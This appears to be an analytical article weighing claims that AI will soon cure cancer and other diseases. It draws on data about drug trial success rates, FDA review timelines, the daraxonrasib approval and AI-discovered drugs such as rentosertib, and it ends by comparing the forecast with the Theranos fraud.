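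AI could search past trials for early measurements that predicted later outcomes. It would need data from completed trials that recorded both, which companies often keep to themselves. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted as a surrogate for later outcomes in osteoporosis. She blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and a slow, opaque regulatory process, not on the science. Better analysis alone would not have fixed most of these problems. She thinks proving that a treatment for ageing extends life could take decades, and Amodei agrees that reliable early measurements may be the most important thing ageing researchers lack.

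### Fewer failures or faster trials?

About 10% of drugs that start phase 1 human trials eventually win approval, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Pharmaphorum's *AI in clinical trials* puts the figure at 6.7%.

The biotechnology trade group BIO found that between 2011 and 2020 about 52% of drugs passed phase 1, 29% passed phase 2 and 58% passed phase 3, and that regulators approved 91% of those submitted to them. Multiplying these rates gives a 7.9% chance, or about one in 13, that a drug entering phase 1 will be approved. Phase 2 is the hardest because it is usually the first serious test of whether the drug helps people with the disease. A safe, well-designed molecule can still fail there if it acts on the wrong target.

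Suppose companies have ten unrelated drugs for one disease, each with a 7.9% chance of approval. The chance that at least one is approved is 56%. If AI doubled the success rate in phase 2, each drug's chance of approval would double too, and the chance of at least one approval would rise to 82%. If AI instead made trials twice as fast, companies could test a second batch of ten in the same time, and the chance of at least one approval among the twenty would be 81%.

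The two improvements are almost equally good at producing a treatment, but the faster trials require testing 20 drugs instead of ten and giving many more patients drugs that don't work. Better choices therefore matter more when money and volunteers are scarce. The *Integration* review attributes about 75% of the cost of drug development to failures. IQVIA's *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* estimates that a company would save $383 million per approved drug if it raised its phase 2 success rate from the median to the top quarter.

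Early evidence suggests that AI improves a drug's odds of passing phase 1, but not yet phase 2. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared drugs that small companies had developed with and without AI. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-assisted drugs passed phase 1, well above the rate for similar companies. In phase 2 they did no better than the others. The sample was small, and too few had reached the end of phase 3 to judge. Most of these companies had used AI to design a molecule for a target that scientists already knew. That might explain the pattern, because a better molecule is more likely to be safe and to behave well in the body, but it can't make up for a badly chosen target.

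AI would need to learn more from human patients to choose better targets. Teslo points out that developers train most current systems on data from cells and animals, so better predictions depend on data from early trials, and that data arrives slowly. This is a reason to speed up small, early trials first, even though large ones take longer.

### Changing the rules of trials

Teslo's main proposal is to copy Australia, where an ethics committee approves most early trials and researchers only have to notify the national regulator, which can still inspect or stop them. In the United States, researchers normally need both an ethics committee's approval and the FDA's permission to start. Teslo reports that Australian sites can begin treating patients about twice as fast, though she bases this on informal interviews with industry leaders. The change would help AI learn from human data sooner,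 but it wouldn't shorten a three-year phase 3 trial.

Amodei suggests that AI could help improve the trial system or even create new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. He also hopes for laboratory models and simulations accurate enough that fewer trials in people would be needed. If they worked, they would save time and raise success rates, but researchers could confirm their accuracy only by comparing their predictions with the results of human trials.

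Some researchers already use adaptive trials, which let them change the plan according to rules set in advance, such as dropping a dose that isn't working. Tufts CSDD found that adaptive trials run between 2013 and 2019 enrolled 45% fewer patients than traditional ones and finished 86 days sooner. Companies may choose this design for questions that are easier to answer, so the design may not explain all of the difference. Master protocols, which test several treatments or diseases within one trial, took 1.9 years longer than traditional trials, but they could still be faster overall if they replaced several separate trials.

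Brian O'Dwyer, who runs clinical development at IQVIA, argues in Applied Clinical Trials that AI can also shorten the gaps between trials by helping companies decide sooner whether to continue and prepare earlier for the next phase. These gaps grew by three months in 2025. IQVIA sells services to drug developers, and O'Dwyer offers no measurement of the time saved, but the idea is plausible because nobody has to wait for a disease to progress during a gap.

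## Would approval, manufacturing and payment hold treatments back?

After a successful trial, a company still has to get regulatory approval, make the treatment in quantity and find someone to pay for it, and doctors have to prescribe it. Several of Amodei's critics mentioned these steps, mostly in passing. Wong named manufacturing and dealings with the FDA, and Shrivastav listed regulatory assessment among the stages AI cannot remove. According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review said that a drug company also needs factories, regulatory work and a sales force of several thousand people.

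Jankowski (2024) made the fullest argument almost two years before the roadshow, in *Amodei's compressed century stops at deployment*, a short post on his own website. He accepts that AI could plausibly fit 100 years of science into ten, but argues that insurers, malpractice liability, hospital routines, doctors' habits and the FDA will not speed up to match, so treatments will pile up before they reach patients.

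No current or former drug regulator seems to have answered Amodei publicly. The closest respondent was Lauterbach, who used to run the health ministry that oversees Germany's drug regulator.

### What the FDA does with an application

The company sends the FDA its laboratory and trial results, along with a description of how it makes the drug. The agency takes up to 60 days to check that the application is complete enough to review. Doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists then examine it, often repeating the company's analyses with data on individual patients. Inspectors may visit the factory and the trial hospitals. The FDA then either approves the drug or sends a letter listing the problems.

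For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to finish a standard review within about 12 months of submission and a priority review within about eight, including an initial 60-day check. Priority review is for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition, which should include any drug capable of eliminating cancer or Alzheimer's.

Regulatory review is a small part of the total time. In the earlier example of a treatment that takes 14 years, cutting the one-year review to a month would save less than 7% of that time. But review would matter more if everything else became faster. Amodei thinks a drug that works very well could get through its trials in about a year. An eight-month priority review would then take up 40% of the time from first human test to approval.

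The FDA affects the schedule much more through the evidence it requires, because companies plan their trials around it years in advance. For drugs taken long term for conditions that are not life-threatening, international guidelines generally expect about 1,500 people to have taken the drug, at least 100 of them for a year. Companies also normally need 12 months of data on how well the product keeps in storage. They usually collect both kinds of data during trials that take longer anyway, but together these requirements would make it very hard to get a cholesterol pill from first human test to approval in a year, however well it worked.

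A regulator can change such rules. Marty Makary, who ran the FDA until May 2026, announced in a medical journal that February that the agency would normally ask for one main trial instead of two. Companies can run two trials at once, so requiring only one saves money and volunteers more than time. The change may not last. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reported in July that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, was retreating from policies Makary had issued in journals.

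The US health department has a plan, Operation Trialblazer, to speed up drug research. Bilodeau (2026) questioned whether it would be enough for American trials to catch up with China's, in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*.

### Daraxonrasib: a review in five weeks

Makary's most dramatic shortcut was a voucher, introduced in June 2025, that promised an FDA decision on a drug within one to two months. To qualify, the drug had to serve one of five national priorities, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). The FDA met voucher holders more often, read parts of their applications as they arrived and put their drugs before a council of experts from several disciplines.

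One drug to benefit was daraxonrasib, a daily pill for pancreatic cancer that Revolution Medicines sells as Rasonque. It blocks RAS, a protein that drives the growth of most of these tumours. The FDA (2026) approved it for adults whose cancer has spread and who have already had drug treatment or cannot take a combination of drugs.

The evidence came from a randomized trial of 500 patients at 59 sites in six countries. Median survival was 13.2 months on the pill and 6.7 months on chemotherapy, according to OncLive's *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib for Metastatic Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma* (2026). Researchers had followed patients for 3.2 to 15.9 months by the analysis cutoff, so the first patients joined about 16 months before that date and the last about three months before it.

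| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | First human test |
| October 2024 | First patient joins the phase 3 trial |
| November 2025 | Last patient joins |
| 10 February 2026 | Cutoff for the first analysis of survival |
| By early June 2026 | Researchers present and publish the results |
| 22 July 2026 | Company submits its application |
| 26 August 2026 | FDA approves the drug |
| March 2027 | The FDA's deadline without the voucher |

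The pill took a little over four years from first human test to approval, about half the usual time. The formal review lasted 35 days, roughly 2% of the total. The company took more than five months after the cutoff date to complete its application, and AI that writes reports might shorten that stage. The 35 days may understate the FDA's work, however, if reviewers had already read parts of the application.

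The FDA approved the pill 6.5 months before its deadline. That is a short time in drug development, but half of the trial's chemotherapy patients died within 6.7 months. Czopek (2026) explained in June that some patients could get the pill before approval through a special programme for people with life-threatening diseases (*Pill shows promise for treating pancreatic cancer. Now what?*).

Daraxonrasib also complicates Amodei's argument that very effective drugs need only small trials. The pill cut the death rate by 60%, and by the standard formula about 37 deaths are enough to detect an effect that large. Revolution recruited 500 people because it couldn't know in advance how large the benefit would be, and because it had to measure side effects and compare patients with different mutations. A company needs good reason to expect a huge effect before it can plan a much smaller trial.

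And the four years of testing followed decades of research. Scientists first found mutated RAS genes in human tumours in 1982.

### Could every drug get a five-week review?

Jankowski wrote that the FDA's investment in AI would speed up its reviews "by some, not by 10x". A tenfold gain is possible, since the FDA reviewed daraxonrasib about ten times as fast as its standard target and seven times as fast as its priority target. But *Revolution drug heralded as a pancreatic cancer breakthrough cleared by FDA* (Wu, 2026) credits the drug's voucher for that speed, not AI.

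It is much less clear that the FDA could do this routinely. It awarded only 22 vouchers, and none after Makary left. Reuters reported in November that the agency was phasing out the programme, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA shelves Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher program* (2026). McGovern reports that the health department says the pilot continues. If AI led to ten times as many successful drugs, the FDA would need many more reviewers, or AI it trusted to do much of their work, just to meet its current targets.

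Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the vouchers' one- to two-month timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, RAPS's report from a conference in Philadelphia. He was not answering Amodei, but his criticism points to a risk in Amodei's scenario, because reviewers know least about new kinds of treatment.

AI could also help the reviewers check calculations and find inconsistencies across thousands of pages. The FDA had embraced AI under Makary, but Bilodeau reported in July 2026 that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain (*The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*).

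Europe is slower at this stage. The European Medicines Agency allows 210 days for a standard assessment, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. The European Commission then makes the formal decision, and the whole process usually takes more than a year. After that, each country decides whether to pay. In the drug industry's own survey, the average wait from European approval to availability was about 19 months, ranging from around four months in Germany to more than two years in Portugal.

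### Making enough of it

Companies usually prepare for large-scale production during trials, so this seldom delays approval by years. The faster trials Amodei forecasts would leave less time to prepare, so companies would have to build factories before knowing whether the drug worked, as governments paid vaccine makers to do during the COVID-19 pandemic.

How hard it is to make enough of a drug depends on the product and the number of patients. Daraxonrasib is a pill for a cancer diagnosed in about 67,000 Americans a year. Semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy, is an injection that tens of millions of people could use, and it reduces heart attacks in some of them. It was in shortage in the United States from 2022 until early 2025, even though its maker had strong reasons to produce more. A successful new drug for heart disease or Alzheimer's could be in similar demand.

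The personalised cancer treatments that Amodei hopes for can't be made in one large batch. CAR-T therapy already has this limitation, and preparing each patient's cells typically takes weeks. Automation could make this faster and cheaper, but someone still has to build the equipment and show that every batch is safe.

MIT Technology Review's point about factories and sales staff is a better argument against Anthropic becoming a drug company than against Amodei's forecast. AI companies can leave production and sales to firms such as Novo Nordisk. Newcomers can also manage a launch. Incorvaia (2026), in *As RevMed preps for ‘historic’ pancreatic cancer launch, questions linger*, called Revolution inexperienced, but financial analysts expected its pill to sell extremely well.

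### Who pays, and how soon?

Revolution set a list price of $39,800 for 30 days of daraxonrasib, or more than $477,000 a year. That is over twice the price of Keytruda, the world's best-selling cancer drug, according to Jensen (2026), in *Revolution pancreatic cancer drug should quickly become a blockbuster, analysts say*. Partly because of the high price, analysts at Evercore ISI raised their sales forecast to $2.4 billion for 2027 and $15.1 billion by 2034, for pancreatic cancer alone, which suggests they expect insurers to pay.

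At list price, $2.4 billion buys about 5,000 patient-years of treatment. Discounts would increase that number, but the sixfold rise by 2034 suggests that even such a welcome drug will take years to reach its full market. Part of the growth would have to come from wider use. Wahner (2026), in *Daraxonrasib’s Expanding Reach Signals a New Phase of RAS Inhibition*, reports that developers are now turning to earlier treatment, other tumours and combinations with other drugs, which will need their own trials.

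Jankowski says consistent insurance coverage comes 24 to 48 months after approval, and that private insurers follow Medicare, the government programme for older Americans, by 6 to 12 months. He gives no source, and the figures look too high for a cancer pill. Medicare's drug plans must cover nearly all cancer drugs, and in 2026 they cap a patient's spending on covered prescriptions at $2,100 a year. In the JAMA Health Forum study, the median time to insurance coverage was only about a year longer than the usual figure for approval. The comparison is rough because it involves different sets of drugs, but it suggests a shorter delay than Jankowski's.

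He also expects malpractice insurers to need five to seven years of data on "novel AI-assisted treatments". The wait could delay software that recommends care, but it has little relevance to a pill that AI helped design, because a doctor who prescribes it takes on much the same liability as with any other new drug.

His argument fits Alzheimer's better. Lecanemab received an early form of approval in January 2023, but Medicare largely refused to pay for it until full approval six months later. Even then, hospitals had to confirm that patients had amyloid in the brain, give them infusions every two weeks and scan them repeatedly for swelling and bleeding. Eisai, the drug's maker, had aimed to treat 10,000 Americans by the end of March 2024, but only about 2,000 were taking it that January. A treatment that worked much better would give hospitals a stronger reason to adapt, though they would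 still need the scanners and staff.

Doctors' trust also depends on how well a treatment works. Jankowski expects doctors to adopt new treatments at the traditional pace, but an audience of cancer specialists gave the daraxonrasib results a standing ovation. One specialist told Czopek that the data "brought tears to my eyes". Persuading doctors takes longer when the benefit is small or appears only after years.

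### An approved treatment is not a vanished disease

On the day of the approval, Danish Nagda, a doctor who owns shares in Revolution, told Fortune that we were "maybe half a decade away from the post-cancer era" (Gioino, 2026, *Why Wall Street sees a $39,800 pancreatic cancer pill as proof*). The pill did far better than chemotherapy in its trial, but the prognosis is still terrible. Among patients with the most common group of RAS mutations, 53% of those taking the pill were alive after a year, compared with 19% of those on chemotherapy.

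The pill also doesn't prevent new cases, so its success could leave more people living with cancer, as could Kirchuk's goal of making cancer a chronic disease. The FDA gave daraxonrasib a designation for rare diseases, generally defined in the United States as those affecting fewer than 200,000 people. Pancreatic cancer falls below that limit partly because it kills so quickly.

Good treatments for heart disease are old and cheap, but many people don't benefit from them. In 2021–2023, only about a fifth of American adults with high blood pressure had it under control, according to the National Center for Health Statistics. AI might help by finding untreated patients and reminding people to take their pills, which would not require a new drug or a phase 3 trial.

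Hepatitis C, a viral infection of the liver, has persisted for years after a cure became available. The first of a new generation of pills reached the American market in December 2013, and such pills now cure more than 95% of the patients who take them. A course of the first pill cost $84,000, and many insurers initially restricted treatment to the sickest patients. Government researchers later studied Americans whose infections were detected between 2013 and 2021, and found that only about a third had cleared the virus by the end of 2022.

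If a cure for one of Amodei's four diseases had gone on sale on the day of the roadshow and spread at the same pace as the hepatitis C pills, most patients would still have the disease close to his deadline. A cure for cancer would probably spread faster, because many people with hepatitis C have no symptoms or little access to care.

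## What has AI delivered in medicine so far?

By late November 2026, neither the FDA nor the European Medicines Agency had approved a drug discovered by AI, according to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, an anonymous online tally. A week earlier, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* had also shown no FDA approvals. In September, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) wrote that "rhetoric is no substitute for results", summing up the sceptics' view in *AI is not yet driving drug development*.

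The lack of approvals is weaker evidence against AI than it looks, because few of these drugs have had time to finish their trials. In January 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo began testing a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, which they presented as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials but later dropped. A successful drug that entered trials that month would win approval in spring 2028 if it took the median 8.3 years.

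By July 2025, 117 AI-enabled drug candidates from 63 companies had entered human trials, according to one tally. If they succeed at the industry's usual rate of 7.9%, about nine will win approval.

### The dispute over zasocitinib

A drug counts here as AI-discovered if AI largely found its biological target or designed its molecule. Using AI to write the trial report is not enough. The FDA doesn't record whether developers used AI, as IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) points out, so any announcement of the "first" approval will depend on the announcer's definition of "AI-discovered".

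That announcement could come in March 2027, when the FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In a trial, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% on Sotyktu, an approved pill, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). BioPharma Dive reports that the Japanese company Takeda agreed to pay $4 billion for the drug in December 2022.

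BioSpace describes zasocitinib as "designed with AI". In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, a researcher on the project said the drug binds its target about as tightly as the team expected from the AI design. But Nimbus, the American company that discovered it, combined machine learning with simulations based on physics, and AIAIAI.FYI reports that the AI label is disputed. AI didn't find the target, since the earlier drug Sotyktu acts on the same enzyme, TYK2.

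If zasocitinib counts, it is the best evidence so far that AI can help chemists design a better molecule than a competitor's. It doesn't suggest that AI makes the whole process quick. The tally traces the drug to modelling from around 2016, so it will have taken about 11 years to reach the FDA's decision. The drug is for psoriasis, which is not among the diseases in the roadshow line.

### Rentosertib, from target to phase 3

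Rentosertib fits the label better, because AI helped find both its target and its molecule. Insilico Medicine, a company listed in Hong Kong, is developing it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the disease but don't cure it.

The company's scientists describe the search in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024). Their software used data from patients' tissue, maps of how genes interact, and text from publications, grant applications and clinical trials to rank genes by how promising they looked as targets. The team limited the search to one broad family of proteins and favoured new targets for the disease that a small molecule could block. The protein TNIK ranked first.

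A second AI system then proposed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, and chemists made and tested some of them. The early ones blocked the protein well, but they dissolved poorly and liver tissue broke them down quickly, so the team revised the design until it arrived at rentosertib.

Researchers had already studied the protein TNIK as a cancer target, and other scientists had published its structure with drug-like molecules attached. The AI then linked it to lung scarring. This supports both Amodei's view that useful ideas lie unnoticed in existing knowledge and his critics' view that AI needs other people's measurements.

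Ren and colleagues also tested their target-finding method by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it predicted the targets that drug companies later took up. This is a sensible test of whether the software can predict the industry's choices, but a weaker test of whether it can find targets that work, because the industry often picks targets that fail.

The scientists took about 18 months to go from the target to a molecule ready for formal preclinical work. *AI Meets IPF*, the company's own account, gives 30 months from the start of the project to clinical testing.

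| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| About mid-2019 | Project begins |
| Late 2021 | First human test |
| June 2023 | First patients join the phase 2a trial |
| August 2024 | Last patient finishes phase 2a |
| June 2025 | Researchers publish the results |
| September 2026 | First patient takes the drug in phase 3 |
| Late 2029 to late 2030 | Approval, if the lead investigator is right |

In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that the lead investigator expected rentosertib's approval to take three to four years if all went well. The drug would then take eight to nine years from first human test to approval, about the same as an ordinary drug. Even with its fast start, the whole project would take 10 to 11 years.

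The longest pause so far was the 25 months between the last patient finishing phase 2a and the first patient starting phase 3. That is longer than the 18 months the scientists took to go from a target to a molecule, even though Insilico skipped phase 2b, a second mid-stage trial, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*.

### Does rentosertib work?

The company first tested rentosertib in healthy people, including 78 volunteers in one phase 1 trial, and found no serious obstacle to testing it in patients. The phase 2a trial then enrolled 71 patients at 22 hospitals and clinics in China. It randomly assigned each patient to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

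The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025). In the trials that led to the approval of nintedanib, one of the existing drugs, patients on placebo lost a little over 200 millilitres in a year, so a lasting gain of this size would be valuable.

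But only 18 patients took the highest dose and 17 took the placebo. The two groups differed by about 119 millilitres. A rough calculation from the published ranges gives a margin of error of about 125 millilitres either way, so the true benefit could be twice as large or zero. The highest dose also produced the best result of the three, and the best of several results tends to overstate the true benefit.

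The safety results are less reassuring than the company's account suggests. *AI Meets IPF* describes a low rate of serious adverse events in all groups, but AJMC reports that seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose (39%) had one, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. Chance could also explain that difference, but 39% is not a low rate. Liver damage and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

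The phase 3 trial should give much clearer results. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to enrol 320 patients and give them either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. If the company splits them equally and their results vary as much as before, the margin of error will shrink from 125 millilitres to about 40. A year is also long enough to see whether an early gain lasts, and more patients will make the side effects easier to judge.

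The lead investigator's estimate of three to four years may prove optimistic. The phase 2a trial recruited its 71 patients in nine months, or about eight a month. At that pace, recruiting 320 would take 40 months, and the last to join would still need a year of treatment. At twice the pace, recruitment and treatment would take about 32 months, leaving roughly a year for analysis and review within the four years.

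Rentosertib is still an encouraging example of faster preclinical work. The company claims to reach a candidate molecule in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with an industry norm of two and a half to four years, after making only 60 to 200 molecules per project. On its figures, this stage takes a third to a half as long as usual, which is a real saving but far less than the tenfold speed-up in the earlier worked example.

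### How have the other drugs fared?

Some drug candidates identified by AI failed early. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026), a survey for BioPharma Dive and PharmaVoice, cites a Verge Genomics drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The drug never got beyond an early trial.

Others failed late, including another of Sumitomo's AI-discovered drugs, ulotaront, for schizophrenia. Its discoverers found it without first choosing a target, by using software to analyse how mice behave after taking a compound. Patients improved significantly in phase 2, but in 2023 the larger phase 3 trials did not repeat the result, as MedCity News (2023) reported. Sumitomo blamed an unusually strong response to the placebo.

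Ulotaront is the closest of these examples to the roadshow line, because it was meant to treat schizophrenia, a mental illness. Its failure illustrates how hard it can be to measure whether a psychiatric drug works. Without biological markers, researchers depend largely on patients' own accounts, and patients on placebo may also report feeling much better. Even an ideal drug designed by AI would still need a trial that could detect its benefit.

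Recursion, an American company, has a more mixed record. Its lead drug, for abnormal clusters of blood vessels in the brain, gave disappointing results, and a drug for a rare inherited tumour condition also had a setback. In May 2025 the company shelved three drug candidates to save money, according to Fortune (2025).

Recursion has had better results with REC-4881, a drug for people who develop hundreds or thousands of polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. PharmaVoice reports that patients' polyp burden fell by a median of 43% over three months, and that in most of them the reduction persisted 12 weeks after they stopped taking the drug. Polyp burden is a surrogate endpoint, but a plausible one, because removing polyps can prevent cancer. Takeda had already created the molecule and Recursion's AI found a new use for it, so the drug counts as AI-discovered only on a generous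 reading of the definition.

| Drug | Condition | Part AI played | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped to design the molecule; disputed | FDA decision due in March 2027 |
| Rentosertib | Lung scarring | Target and molecule | In phase 3 |
| REC-4881 | Inherited bowel polyps | New use for an existing molecule | In phase 1b/2, due to finish in 2027 |
| Ulotaront | Schizophrenia | Screening of effects on mice | Failed in phase 3 in 2023 |
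| VRG50635 | ALS | Identified the candidate | Stopped after an early trial |

Success rates are a better guide than individual cases, which can make AI look either useless or brilliant. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules from companies founded around AI passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. Only about 40% passed phase 2, roughly in line with the industry's record, though the sample was small. Roland reported the same pattern from more recent data.

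The phase 1 advantage would be valuable even if later success rates stayed the same. If 85% of drugs passed phase 1 instead of 52%, about 13% would reach approval instead of 7.9%, and the 117 candidates would yield about 15 approved drugs rather than nine. But most of these drugs would presumably work about as well as today's treatments, because passing a safety test doesn't make a drug more effective.

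Recursion's leaders also publicly aimed to discover 100 drug candidates that would reach clinical trials in the company's first decade. Roughly ten years on, it had four, according to Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short*. This shows how easily people running an AI company can overestimate what their tools will do in biology, though it doesn't show that Amodei's forecast will fail, because he expects much more powerful AI than Recursion had.

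Recursion's shares have fallen from $18 at their debut to just under $4, and Exscientia's had lost about 80% of their value by the time it agreed to a takeover by Recursion in 2024, according to Bell (2026), in *Iambic CEO on taking an AI drug company public*. Iambic, a newer rival, raised $150 million in October 2026, and its shares rose by more than 50% within days. Share prices reflect investors' hopes, and Iambic's early gain is no better evidence about its drugs than Recursion's debut price was about Recursion's.

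### Isomorphic Labs and the technology companies

Investors are putting money into the field again, most of all into Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Google's parent, Alphabet, created in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. Hassabis runs both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind. Isomorphic raised $5 billion in November 2026, almost three times what venture capitalists put into all AI drug companies in 2021, the peak year.

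Isomorphic has yet to test a drug in people. Hassabis had hoped to begin trials by the end of 2025, and the company later moved its target to the end of 2026. The delay is some evidence against his suggestion that AI could cut years of drug discovery to months or weeks. Isomorphic may be slow partly because it spent its first years building general tools, which could make later projects quicker. But after five years it has no results in patients to support his forecast, while Insilico took rentosertib from an idea to human tests in about half that time.

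According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review argued in its December article that the technology industry has never created a successful drug company. Calico, for example, which Google founded in 2013 to study ageing, still has no approved drug.

However, technology companies' record is too short to prove that they can't bring drugs to market. Successful drug companies can also take decades to establish themselves. Regeneron, one of the most admired in the United States, opened in 1988 and won its first drug approval in 2008. And if established drug makers used AI well, it could transform medicine without any technology company selling a drug.

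Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, told MIT Technology Review that staff use AI "for everything", including drafting documents and summarising thousands of safety reports from the 140 countries where Pfizer sells drugs. The company has also built its own generative model, FLOWR. But Boshoff described the gains as gradual, with AI "creeping into everything we are doing".

Boshoff aims to double the number of promising drugs that Pfizer can successfully test in late-stage studies. That would be a remarkable achievement for a company of that size, but it is a fifth of the tenfold increase that Amodei forecasts for major discoveries, and it concerns output rather than speed. However, Boshoff is talking about what a large company can plan for now, and a cautious executive would not normally set targets on the assumption that someone else will soon invent powerful AI.

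### More ideas than anyone can test

Scientists report modest but widespread gains. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week.

Someone who saves seven hours in a 45-hour week does the same work in 38 hours, which is about 18% faster. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and Google has an interest in a high figure. Even if the figure is accurate, the gain is far below tenfold. Hours saved also don't fully measure AI's value to research, because one good idea can be worth more than a year of saved time.

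In the same survey, about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers concluded that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

This is early evidence for Javorsky's argument that science is short of lab space and equipment rather than clever people, but it doesn't settle the matter. A longer list of ideas is useful if AI can also pick out the best ones, and Amodei's virtual biologists would run experiments as well as suggest them. So far, though, AI seems to be better at giving these scientists ideas to test than at helping them do the testing.

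Anthropic's own results in biology are still early. The new enzyme system that its AI agents found in September has no known function yet, and the company's drug programmes are mostly preclinical. According to Newsroom America, Anthropic has been hiring biologists and buying biotechnology companies, which gives it more capacity to test ideas but is not itself a medical result.

CRISPR shows how long it can take to turn such a discovery into a treatment, even once scientists know what it is for. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program the system to cut chosen stretches of DNA, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it 11 years later. If Anthropic's enzymes proved equally useful tomorrow and took as long to develop, the first treatment would arrive in late 2037.

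### Old drugs and newer AI

Almost everything in this record comes from AI much weaker than today's. Insilico's scientists chose TNIK and designed rentosertib before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and the modelling behind zasocitinib is even older. None of these teams had anything like the independent virtual biologists Amodei described in his 2024 essay, so their disappointing phase 2 results can't refute his forecast, which was about powerful AI.

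Rentosertib offers little support for Amodei's forecast. AI found an overlooked target for the drug and shortened the preclinical work, but the drug's benefit is not yet proven, and a modest treatment for one lung disease would be far from a century of progress. People who cite it as proof that AI is already transforming medicine are relying on a difference between two groups of fewer than 20 patients each.

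Better AI would change some parts of this record more than others. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial would have to follow patients for a year however the drug was designed. A stronger model might have chosen a better target or noticed the liver problems earlier. It might also have shortened the 25-month gap between trials, but only if the delay came from analysis and planning rather than money or permissions.

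The comparable record for today's models will also take years to appear. A project that started in December 2026 and moved at rentosertib's pace would begin testing its drug in volunteers in mid-2029 and have mid-stage results in early 2032. Cutting the 30 months before human testing to three would bring those results forward to the end of 2029. Until then, most of the evidence about AI-discovered drugs in patients will come from systems that their makers now consider obsolete.

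## Was it right to tell investors this?

No regulator has yet approved an AI-discovered drug, so Amodei's medical forecast was a promise, and he made the boldest version of it to people deciding whether to buy shares. Singh reported that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had first given investors. The sale was worth $81.34 billion, nearly all of it for the company. Each extra dollar on the share price added $980 million to the sale, so Anthropic had a lot to gain from investors' optimism, whatever its source.

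Nobody has shown that the roadshow line affected the price. Anthropic earns money by selling access to Claude, and an investor could want the shares without expecting any progress against cancer. But Constantin had pointed out in August that the price Anthropic's backers hoped for depended almost entirely on what the technology would do in the future, and people who buy shares on that basis are partly paying for forecasts.

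The timing also matters because Amodei made his claim that the four diseases would be "relics of the past" while investors were still deciding whether to buy into the offering. He made his more careful debut remarks after Anthropic had set the price.

### The comparison with Elizabeth Holmes

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, an American company that claimed it could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood. It raised more than $700 million from investors before journalists and regulators found that its technology did not work as she had said.

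Marcus wrote that Amodei's promises "would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush", and he collected posts from people who made the same comparison. The writer Geoff Shullenberger said he didn't know what to tell anyone who couldn't see "at least some parallels". The virologist Angela Rasmussen responded to the forecast by parodying Theranos, promising to "test for every disease on earth" with a single drop of blood. Her joke had 265,000 views when Marcus copied it, more than twice as many as Topol's judgment that the cures were impossible. Alheli Picazo also mentioned Theranos and argued that the more fantastical such promises become, the less reason there is to trust the executives or their products.

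The Washington Times (2026) had already mentioned Holmes in connection with Anthropic in April, before the roadshow. It listed her with Travis Kalanick of Uber and Adam Neumann of WeWork as technology bosses who "fly too close to the sun". It was complaining about careless management, including Anthropic's accidental leak of its own source code. That comparison was much milder than the ones in November, because no court has convicted Kalanick or Neumann of fraud.

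The journalist Charlotte Alter asked how Amodei's claim that AI can cure cancer was meaningfully different from Elizabeth Holmes's claim that Theranos could test blood. She took both to mean that it might one day be possible, and questioned why Holmes was considered a fraud and Amodei was not.

### How does a forecast differ from a false claim?

Alter was too generous to Holmes, who presented her tests as already working, not just as something that might work one day. Theranos sold them to patients in Walgreens pharmacies from 2013. Its own device could run only about a dozen of the more than 200 tests it offered, and staff ran most of the others on other manufacturers' machines. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Holmes also told investors that the American military was using Theranos's technology in Afghanistan. These claims were false when she made them, and she was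 in a position to know that. In January 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

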